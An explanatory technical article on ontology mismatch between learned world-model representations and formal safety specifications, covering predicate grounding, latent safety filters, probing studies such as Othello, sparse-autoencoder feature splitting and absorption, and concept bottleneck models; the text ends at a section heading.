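# Ontology mismatch between learned representations and formal specification languages

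## World models, formal specifications and the map between them

In AI safety research, an ontology is the set of variables and distinctions that a model or a language uses to describe the world. An engineer who wants a mathematical guarantee about an AI system usually has to work with two ontologies. People write the specification, a formula that states which behaviour is acceptable, using named variables such as "pedestrian" or "valve open". The neural network that predicts what will happen next uses unnamed internal variables that it learns in training. These may not match the named variables, even when the network predicts well. Someone therefore has to translate between the two sets of variables before a proof about the network can establish anything about pedestrians.

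### The guaranteed-safe architecture

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies a proof, or a weaker assurance such as a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier could check only how the system's outputs depend on its inputs. For a self-driving car, it could check that a certain camera image never produces a throttle command, but not what happens on the road, which is what people care about.

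In the paper's appendix, such a system is a tuple of a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The translation is part of the specification rather than a separate item in the tuple, because anyone who writes a function of the world model must already know, for example, which of the model's states contain a pedestrian.

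Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to describe the state of the world in enough detail to express the specification. A traffic model that records only the number and speeds of objects on the road may forecast congestion very well, but no formula over its variables can single out pedestrians. They also note that a more abstract state space can make some specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

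The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. At Level 0 there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which would include most learned world models in robotics. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made. At Level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physics, meaning a simpler model whose possible behaviours include everything the detailed one can do. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 4 is still an ambition; *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)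 lists sound abstractions of physical laws among its research directions and calls them challenging to construct. Even a Level 4 model would need a translation between the terms of physics and specification terms such as "pedestrian".

Specifications have their own scale. Level 0 is again nothing, Level 1 is a pool of human judges, and Level 2 is a natural-language text that a black-box AI system interprets. Level 3 consists of hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. At Level 5, AI assembles the specification from human-audited parts. Level 6 is a comprehensive hand-written specification, and Level 7 is a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts.

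Level 4 matters most here. The top of the specification is ordinary logic, which a person can read, but the formula calls neural components that nobody has interpreted. These components hold "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". They are useful because no one can write out by hand what makes a patch of camera pixels a pedestrian, but a network trained for the purpose (a specification network) can learn it from examples. However, a reader can check every symbol of the formula and still not know which situations it is about. Level 3 avoids the neural components only where the world model already contains the needed variable, as a hand-built simulator of a chemical plant may contain one for each valve.

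### Predicates and a rule for a vehicle

The smallest piece of a specification is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false in a given situation. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, call it an atomic proposition and illustrate it with a robot moving around a floor plan, where one proposition is "the robot is in the lab". A labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions true in it. The logic applies only to the resulting sequence of sets, which for a drive from the charging station to the kitchen is {lab, charger, wifi}, then {lab, wifi}, then {kitchen, wifi}.

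Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "not" and "if". X means "at the next step", U "until", F "eventually" and G "always". G φ holds when φ holds at every step of the sequence, and Tumova and colleagues single out G as the operator that expresses safety.

Now take a vehicle that must never proceed while a pedestrian is ahead. With one predicate ped for "a pedestrian is ahead" and another, move, for "the vehicle is proceeding", the rule is

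G(ped → ¬move)

which reads: at every moment, if a pedestrian is ahead, the vehicle is not proceeding. Put differently, ped and move are never true together, and a single moment at which both are true breaks the rule.

Labelling is easy for the robot because somebody drew the floor plan. The lab is a region on it, and the robot's position is either inside or outside that region. The vehicle has no such drawing. Signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that builds its predicates from thresholds on measured quantities, does not solve this problem. The predicate "the nearest pedestrian is less than 20 metres away" sets an exact threshold on distance, but the system still has to identify the pedestrian.

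### Notation

Let W be the set of world states. A world state includes everything about the street that bears on the rule, and recent history too if the network uses it. An encoder e maps each world state, through the sensors, to a latent state in a set Z. The latent state is the world model's internal encoding of the current situation, and the model predicts how it will change with each action. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the latent state as a statistic that the network has learned from history and that need not equal the physical state; whether it is adequate depends on the question someone later uses it to answer.

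A grounding g maps latent states to truth values. For a given predicate, g(z) is 1 if the predicate counts as true in latent state z and 0 otherwise. In practice g is usually a classifier. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) represents constraints such as "no spill" by classifiers over the latent state, and *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) also treats the grounding of temporal-logic propositions as a classification problem. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, merge the encoder e and g into a single network. It takes an image of a grid world and has one output for each named concept in each cell, such as "wall" or "lava", so the latent state is a list of degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They chose this design because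 nothing in the training of existing neural world models gives the internal features a meaning humans can interpret. However, they assigned the output names themselves, and still had to measure whether the "wall" output is high where the walls are.

Each predicate p also has an intended extension, ext(p), the set of world states in W in which p is true as the people who wrote the rule mean it. Let R be the set of world states that the vehicle and its surroundings can actually reach. A grounding of p is correct if

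g(e(w)) = 1 exactly when w lies in ext(p), for every w in R.

If this fails for some reachable state, the grounding gives p an unintended extension, which is misreference. Misreference is silent when no check in the pipeline reports it, for instance because the test images include none of the states where g is wrong.

The definition is strict because G means "always". A classifier that is right on 99.9% of street scenes is not a correct grounding, and a proof that relies on it no longer shows that the property always holds. Both predicates need a grounding, including move. If the grounding of move tracks the throttle command, a vehicle that rolls downhill towards a crossing with the throttle closed counts as standing still.

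Some misreference is harmless. The vehicle violates the rule only in states that belong to both ext(ped) and ext(move), so a grounding that covers all of these states and some others leads at worst to unnecessary stops, as when a car treats a life-size poster of a person as a pedestrian. Misreference is dangerous when the grounding leaves out states in which the vehicle violates the rule.

### Why an accurate world model leaves g open

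A correct grounding exists exactly when any two reachable world states with the same latent state agree on the predicate. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies cases where this condition fails. If an encoder maps a safe and an unsafe state to the same latent state, any filter that decides from only the latent state and the proposed action must treat both alike, so it is wrong about at least one. A better classifier cannot fix this. A different encoder sometimes can if the first one discarded information that was in the camera image, but it cannot recover information the sensors never recorded.

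The granularity condition in the guaranteed-safe framework rules out this kind of failure by ensuring that a correct g exists. Identifying that g among the alternatives is a separate problem, and the model's accuracy helps surprisingly little with it.

To see why, suppose the world model is perfect. Its prediction function f maps a latent state and an action to the next latent state, and encoding what actually happens next always gives the state that f predicted. Suppose also that f has been extracted from the network without error, as a table over N latent states. The model's accuracy depends only on the world, e and f, not on g, so all 2^N ways of marking latent states as "ped" or "not ped" are compatible with perfect accuracy. With just 20 latent states, there are more than a million such markings. More driving data may improve e and f, but it will not rule out any of these markings unless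 it includes information about which scenes contain pedestrians.

Suppose a world model has four latent states, which encode an adult on the crossing, a person pushing a bicycle, a poster of a person on a bus shelter, and an empty road. One grounding labels the first two states ped, while another labels the adult and the poster ped. The transition table and the formula, G(ped → ¬move), are the same in both cases. Yet under the second grounding, a verifier can correctly certify a policy that drives into the person with the bicycle, because that state is not labelled ped.

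In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) require guarantees for both the mapping of the specification into the latent space and the learned dynamics there. They knew of no earlier method that provided both. Theirs does, on systems with up to 26 dimensions. They define the unsafe region as a convex set in the original system's coordinates, and restrict the encoder so that they can bound the region's image in the latent space from inside and outside. This solves the problem for regions that people can state in coordinates, but "pedestrian" can't be stated that way, which is why people wanted a learned grounding for it.

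Predictive accuracy makes it more likely that a correct grounding exists, and perhaps that it is simple. A network that accurately forecasts how pedestrians behave probably has to distinguish them from lamp posts, and g can use a distinction that the network already draws. Choosing the correct grounding still requires information from outside the predictions, such as labels or human judgement.

### False models and bad rules

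Two other faults can put a vehicle with a valid safety proof into a collision, and people easily confuse them with misreference.

A world model can make false predictions even when every predicate has the right meaning. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor and then picks a rarely visited shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts there. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the same fault in safety filters, where prediction errors can make the safety estimate overconfident. It estimates the prediction error from new observations during operation and corrects the safety estimate accordingly. This works because a false model's predictions differ from what is observed. The same comparison does not detect misreference,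 because the predicted latent state can match the observed one exactly while g attaches the wrong name to it.

The usual allowances for model error do not account for misreference, for the same reason. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple one. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof over n steps should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1−ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001 and a thousand steps, that is about 0.90. If ε is zero, the bound rises to 1, but the person with the bicycle is in as much danger as before. Delgrange measures quality by the abstraction error, which bounds discrepancies in transition probabilities and rewards. The rewards could expose a bad grounding if they came from an independent source of truth about pedestrians, but his proposed pipeline derives the reward model from the specification itself.

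The other fault is a badly chosen rule. G(ped → ¬move) does not protect a cyclist, even if its predicates refer correctly. A vehicle moving at speed also cannot obey it when somebody steps out in front, because braking takes time. Such mistakes are common enough to appear in tutorials. Tumova and colleagues want their robot to avoid an epoxy floor, but their formula ends in ¬G epoxy, which means "not always on the epoxy". A robot can satisfy that by stepping off the floor once. To forbid the floor, the formula should say G ¬epoxy. A careful reader can find this mistake by reading the formula, but could not discover that way that the predicate epoxy picks out the wrong floor.

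A bad rule can't always be clearly distinguished from misreference, because some predicates are vague. Dalrymple and colleagues give "harm" as an example of a term whose boundaries people dispute, and the boundaries of "pedestrian" are unclear too. If nobody has decided whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, ext(ped) has no definite value for that scene, and a grounding can be neither right nor wrong about it. Making that decision is part of writing the rule, and once the rule's writers decide that the child counts, a grounding that leaves her out is misreference.

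## How a network's variables can differ from a specification's

### Testing whether a predicate can be expressed

Mootz and colleagues call the set of world states that map to a latent state its fiber. A predicate has a correct grounding exactly when it has the same truth value at every reachable state within each fiber.

In information theory, the same condition is H(p|Z) = 0, where H(p|Z), the conditional entropy of p given Z, is the average uncertainty about p, in bits, that remains once the latent state is known. Suppose an adult on the crossing, a person pushing a bicycle, a poster of a person and an empty road are equally common, and the encoder gives the adult and the poster the same latent state. Two of the four scenes are ped, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. The latent state determines whether ped is true in half the cases. In the other half, it is the merged state, and ped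 is equally likely to be true or false. H(ped|Z) is therefore 0.5, and even the best grounding misclassifies a quarter of the scenes.

Entropy is an average, so rare cases barely affect it. If one scene in ten thousand contains a pedestrian whom the encoder merges with an empty road, H(ped|Z) may be at most about 0.0015 bits, yet G(ped → ¬move) can fail in that scene. An estimate close to zero therefore does not prove that ped can be expressed in terms of Z.

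Passing the test also shows little about how easy a representation is to interpret. An encoder that discards nothing passes for every predicate that the sensors determine, and so does the raw camera image, which is hard to interpret. Even when a representation passes, the correct grounding may be complicated, and a simpler one that looks right may be wrong.

### Distinctions missing from the latent state

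The clearest measurements of missing distinctions come from latent safety filters. Such a filter checks each action a robot's controller proposes and substitutes a fallback if it predicts failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a failure classifier on the latent state as the safety specification, because constraints on things like spilled liquid are hard to write over conventional state variables.

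*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* shows how a missing distinction can make a real robot fail. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax passes 72°C. The researchers trained one world model on colour video and another on colour and infrared video, using 180 demonstrations, and built a filter on each. Over 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it 85% of the time.

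They also estimated how much information the sensors give about the predicate "overheated". They used I(Y;X)/H(Y), the fraction of the uncertainty about the safety label Y that an observation X removes, which equals 1 when H(Y|X) is zero. To estimate it, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and used the classifier's error to bound the remaining uncertainty. The estimates were 0.221 for colour and 0.801 for infrared. Plain accuracy made colour look much better, at 87% against 97% for infrared. When they weighted safe and unsafe frames equally, accuracy on colour fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

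The estimate is a lower bound, so a low value could mean that the linear classifier was too simple rather than that the information was absent. The wax data for this measurement also came from only 40 trajectories, a tenth of which were held out for evaluation. But there is an independent reason to believe the estimate in this case, since a colour camera does not measure temperature.

A model's latent state may be enough to tell whether a predicate holds now but not to predict whether it will hold later. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour image showed clearly whether rice had spilled (0.962 on the same measure), but not whether the bottle was full. When it was full, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor made this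 mistake once. A verifier evaluates the temporal logic formula G ¬spill on predicted latent states, so even a perfect spill detector will miss a spill that the model does not predict.

In both tasks, the sensors lacked the information. Mootz and colleagues found that an encoder can also discard information about a visible hazard. They simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block at a random location. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity, along with camera images that showed the block. The researchers built three filters. The first used the latent state of a world model, the second used the latent state of a world model with an extra training term for predicting safety labels, and the third used a separate small encoder trained only on the safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

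Then they made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's own latent state did not tell the two scenes apart in any pair. The extra training term raised this to 10% of pairs, and the separate encoder reached 86%. The block had almost no effect on the world model's latent state, where the typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between scenes from different pairs. One reason this can happen is that such a model learns to predict its own next latent state, and an encoder can do well at that while leaving out parts of the image.

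All three filters accepted roughly 2% of hazards overall, but on hazards that the block caused, the filter on the world model's own latent state accepted 15%, while the filter on the separate encoder accepted 3%. The statistical guarantee covered the average hazard, so it held even though the latent-state filter could not react to hazards caused by the block. The experiment used a single simulated environment and a single world model, so it provides little evidence about how often larger models lose obstacles in this way. It does show that a latent state can lose information that the camera captured.

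### Relative frames of reference

Suppose a specification mentions the north pavement, while the network encodes what is to the left and right of the car and, separately, which way the car is heading. Left is north when the car heads east, so a grounding that treats "left" as "north pavement" will pass every test on eastbound drives and fail every test on westbound ones. A correct grounding would combine side with heading, and the latent state contains both.

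The best-known case of this kind involves Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, without the board or the rules, but on new games its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

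Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers on the network's activations, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which base their output on weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares at every layer, only a little better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about as few as 1.7%. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a form that linear probes could not read accurately.

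Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly on the same network because of the labels they were trained to predict. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is, accuracy rose to 99.6% at the best layer, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

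The choice of labels made such a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, coded as 1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product mt. No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product, because m equals the colour on Black's turns and its negative on White's. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to compute the product, which is why it could recover the colour when the linear probe could not.

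In the expressibility test's terms, H(black|Z) was close to zero throughout, but an engineer who had tried only linear probes would have concluded that the network did not represent black discs. The network's frame of reference suits its task because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour.

Later work has supported the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported linear probe accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5% for the relative labels, depending on the layer, and found that the probe works even on a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also concluded that networks trained on move lists learn a representation of the board. However, Othello was an easy case in that there were only a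 few plausible frames to try, and the researchers could check them against the true board for every position.

### One predicate scattered over many variables

Even in the right frame, a concept may not have a single variable to itself. Most of the evidence comes from language models and from sparse autoencoders, a tool researchers built to find such variables.

Individual neurons make poor predicates because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction in the space of activations, with the directions overlapping slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network meant to recover those directions.

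It takes an activation vector x and computes a longer list of numbers,

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

where σ sets negative values to zero or keeps only the largest ones. Most entries of f come out as zero. Each entry is a feature, and each feature has a direction of its own, a column of the matrix W_dec. The autoencoder adds up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths, to rebuild the original vector:

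x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training typically minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective does not require it to learn a "blue" feature that a specification could use as a predicate, true whenever the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with shapes that come in three kinds and three colours. An autoencoder with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.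 The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement because fewer features are active, but in that arrangement no single feature means "blue". The concept can still be expressed as "blue square or blue circle or blue triangle", but whoever writes the grounding has to find all three features.

Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrower features in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a punctuation feature may split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no general punctuation feature.

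Leask and colleagues looked for an autoencoder size that would produce a complete list of features, with none reducible to others, but did not find one in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2 2B, two small language models. When they transferred features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, some of them improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one had missed some information entirely. One such feature responded to the phrase "make sure" and did not closely resemble any of the smaller autoencoder's 768 features.

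Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of a large one, and many features decomposed into simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into features for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The simpler features accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the directions. Still, larger autoencoders both added missing concepts and combined existing ones, and the researchers recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

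### Features with arbitrary exceptions

Splitting is a manageable problem for a specification, because the pieces are usually recognisable and can be joined with "or". Feature absorption is worse. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term for cases where a feature appears to match a concept but does not activate on some instances of it, and more specific features activate instead.

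In one example, an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B has a feature for words that start with S. The feature is a fairly good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). It is active on many S-words but not on "short", where a feature for variants of the word "short" is active instead. To test whether this second feature carried the first-letter information, the researchers switched it off, and the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

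This arrangement scores better on the training objective. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so that the word "short" produces the activation u + v. If each concept has its own feature, both features are active at strength 1, and a penalty on total strength is 2. Alternatively, the "short" feature can point along (u + v)/√2 and reconstruct the activation by itself at strength √2, about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty as long as the "starts with S" feature stays off.

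Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data containing four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the broader concept stopped activating wherever the narrower concept was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

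Many safety predicates involve categories nested within broader ones. For example, everyone pushing a bicycle along the street is a pedestrian, but a "pedestrian" feature might not activate for them if a more specific feature covered them. The "pedestrian" feature would then systematically miss a whole category of people, and test scenes with only ordinary pedestrians would not reveal it. Nobody has shown this in a driving model, but the mechanism requires only a sparsity penalty and a concept that never occurs without a broader one.

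Two papers try to reduce the problem by changing how the autoencoder trains. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the way training applies the penalty to one input at a time, so nothing makes the autoencoder represent a concept the same way across inputs. It adds a term that encourages consistency across a batch, and reports significantly less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds hierarchies into the features.

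*Tree SAE* measures splitting and absorption using the method of Chanin and colleagues. The method selects the few features that best identify a word's first letter, and counts a split if adding one more feature raises F1 by over 0.03. It counts absorption when the selected features miss a letter. First letters suit this purpose because a program can find the correct one for any word. Without a similar source of correct answers about pedestrians, an engineer could not count the exceptions. A better score on first letters is therefore weak evidence about the predicates that a safety specification would use.

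### Features that change with the random seed

If features were the network's own variables, training the autoencoder again should recover the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same pattern in three language models and across several layers and types of autoencoder. However, an older type, which penalises the total strength of the features, was more stable than one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

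*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimates how likely each autoencoder feature is to have a similar counterpart in an independent run. The features that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. Unstable features from different runs also tend to lie in the same regions of activation space, so the seed often affects how the autoencoder draws axes within a region rather than which region it finds.

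*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by contrast, casts doubt on reproducibility, stating in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee it. The findings are compatible because two autoencoders can preserve a model's behaviour equally well and still differ in many individual features. This difference matters for a specification that defines a predicate by a single feature. A concept common in the data may well have a stable feature, but a rare hazard might not, and somebody would have to check its definition again after retraining.

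Some of the mismatch comes from the autoencoder rather than the network. In the first-letter experiments, no autoencoder feature matched a linear probe on the same activations, so the network encoded first letters in a simple form that the autoencoder split up. Autoencoder features are thus a third set of variables between the network's and the specification's, which is one reason to define predicates with probes instead.

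### Cross-cutting categories

Human and learned categories can also overlap without either containing the other. A network that sorts objects on the road by how they move might group a cyclist with a motorcyclist, and a person wheeling a bicycle with a person pushing a pram. If the specification has a predicate "bicycle present", that predicate covers only part of each group.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, devised a way to find such groupings in language encoders without specifying them in advance. They trained a classifier only on a yes-or-no task, such as whether a phrase names an entity, but had it reach its answer through up to 32 unnamed classes. Extra terms in the training objective favored using many classes and assigning each phrase clearly to one. They then compared the classes with human labels such as person, place and date.

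Of the two older encoders tested, ELMo had a clear category for people, while BERT grouped people with places and nationalities. Both grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with ordinals like "first" and "second" and separately from larger numbers. This group cuts across the human category of cardinal number, since it combines some cardinals with words that are not cardinals.

On BERT, a classifier trained on the human labels agreed with them at an F1 of 0.87, while the classes learned without those labels reached 0.48. The human distinctions were largely recoverable, but training without the labels produced different ones. The training terms also influence the classes, so the classes don't directly reflect the encoder.

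*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test of which groupings affect what a network learns next. The researchers took networks trained on Othello games and gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned each network on a small sample of labelled games and looked at its predictions for other games, repeating this with many random labellings. A network that organises games by their boards should give the same prediction for two games that lead to the same board, and its predictions should often differ when the boards differ.

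In all five architectures, networks trained on Othello were worse at distinguishing different boards than untrained networks of the same design. The transformer's score fell from 0.84 untrained to 0.62 trained, where 1 is perfect. The trained networks were especially likely to treat two boards alike if both had the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the right one.

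These networks were trained to predict legal moves, so it makes sense that they group boards by which moves are legal. That grouping doesn't line up with a predicate such as "Black has more discs", because two boards can allow the same moves and have different majorities. The 99.6% that Nanda and colleagues obtained is consistent with this. Their probes were trained on plenty of labelled positions and show that the board can be read from the activations, while Vafa and colleagues show which distinctions a network uses when labels are few. Training a grounding from a few hundred labelled scenes is closer to the situation Vafa and colleagues studied.

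### Shifted boundaries

A learned category may match the human one almost everywhere and differ only near the boundary. A specification could define "close" as less than 20 metres, while a network that learned from braking data separates situations where the car must brake from those where it need not. The two boundaries coincide at one speed, but the network's boundary is farther from the car at higher speeds and closer at lower speeds. Tests with a pedestrian at 5 or 100 metres would probably not show the difference.

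The direction of the shift determines whether it is dangerous. In the wax experiment, the researchers trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. Its latent state still contained little information about whether the wax was overheating (0.15 on the information measure), as expected given the same input. Yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

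The third model's filter acted early. The researchers counted the wax as overheated once its average brightness in the infrared image passed 0.75. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at 0.695 on average (standard deviation 0.073), while the third model's filter intervened at 0.522 and much less consistently (standard deviation 0.208). Its boundary had moved to the safe side, which caused unnecessary interventions, but a shift of the same size in the other direction would have burned the wax.

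Mootz and colleagues measured how coarse such a boundary can be. They divided each latent state space into 100 groups of similar states, combined these with nine groups of similar actions, and counted the safe actions that shared a combined group with at least one hazardous action. A filter that gives one verdict per group must reject all of these to avoid accepting any hazardous action in the data. These safe actions made up 96–97% of the total for the world model's own latent state and 44–46% for the encoder trained on safety labels. The values depend on how finely the space is divided, but the ranking was the same with 50 and 200 groups. A trained classifier can separate safe from hazardous actions more finely than these groups do, and theirs did, but the world model's latent state still helped it little.

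### Human terms without a counterpart

Sometimes a network has learned no category that corresponds to a term in the specification. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the geometry of its orbit without using force, which Newton used to explain the same orbits. If an engineer wrote a specification limiting the force on a satellite, a network that predicted orbits in Kepler's way might have no variable for "force" to refer to.

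Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions. Its predictions on new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for). They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. It predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

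In a larger version of the experiment, researchers fine-tuned the transformer on force magnitudes from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical, such as cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. Three did not contain the distance. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

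Part of the failure could come from the network not distinguishing planets by mass. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone reveal little about it. Positions do show the distance, though, and a network with anything like a force variable should have produced answers that decrease as the distance grows.

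The result also depends on using fine-tuning as the test. It shows that the network could not readily learn force from examples, but not whether some elaborate function of its activations would yield it. For a specification, the practical remedy is to avoid looking for a "force" variable. If the latent state gives the positions, and the masses are available from elsewhere, an engineer can compute the force from Newton's formula and ground only the formula's inputs.

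## Defining predicates with trained networks

An engineer can compute force from positions and masses with a formula, but a specification that refers to a "pedestrian" or "stop sign" has to call a trained component. This gives the predicate an exact meaning, because the component computes a definite function that a verifier can reason about. Engineers still have to test empirically whether the function identifies stop signs, because a proof that takes the function as given can't show this.

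### Probes and concept bottlenecks

The cheapest such component is a linear probe on the latent state. People label a set of scenes, and training finds a vector a and a threshold b so that the rule

g(z) = 1 when a·z > b

matches the labels as closely as possible. This form suits a verifier, which has to add only one linear inequality to the problem it solves.

The only evidence that g is right comes from testing it on other labelled scenes, and even a perfect result leaves room for error. If a probe makes no mistakes on n independent scenes, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a probe with a higher rate would classify all n scenes correctly less than 5% of the time. After 5,000 scenes without a mistake, the limit is 0.06%. A car that evaluates the predicate ten times a second could still get about twenty wrong values an hour, even on roads like those in the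 test.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* that people have to annotate the images by hand, and that the network may entangle its concepts so that no single direction corresponds to the concept in the specification. The annotators must also be able to tell whether the predicate is true, which is not always possible when a model tracks things that people cannot check.

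A concept bottleneck model has the names built in from the start. One part, p, turns the input x into scores for named concepts such as "pedestrian ahead" and "light is red". A second part, r, computes the final output from these scores and receives nothing else. People label the training examples with the concepts as well as the right answer, and training minimises

L_task(r(p(x)), y) + λ L_concept(p(x), c),

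where y is the right answer, c is the list of concept labels, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

This design suits verification because r is small and its inputs have names. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, r has 2^20 possible inputs, about a million, and a program can try them all. This certifies that the car brakes whenever the pedestrian score is 1, but it does not certify p, which may give a person pushing a bicycle a score of 0. If the designers train on rules and task answers alone, without concept labels, the scores may not match their names even on the training scenes.

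Scores between 0 and 1 can also pass unintended information to r. If p outputs 0.71 for pedestrians on dry roads and 0.74 for pedestrians on wet ones, the variable called "pedestrian" also carries information about the weather, which r can use. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before they reach r prevents this but can reduce accuracy.

A recent medical system has the same layout but uses sentences instead of scores. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a vision-language model reads a medical image and writes a report that lists findings and draws a diagnostic impression. GPT-5.2 drafted logical rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians audited the rules. A program translates the findings into logical variables, and the solver Z3 checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under these rules. By design, this guarantees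 only that the report is internally consistent, not that its findings match the image. For example, a report that describes a shadow absent from the scan still passes if its diagnosis follows from that shadow.

### A second network inside the formula

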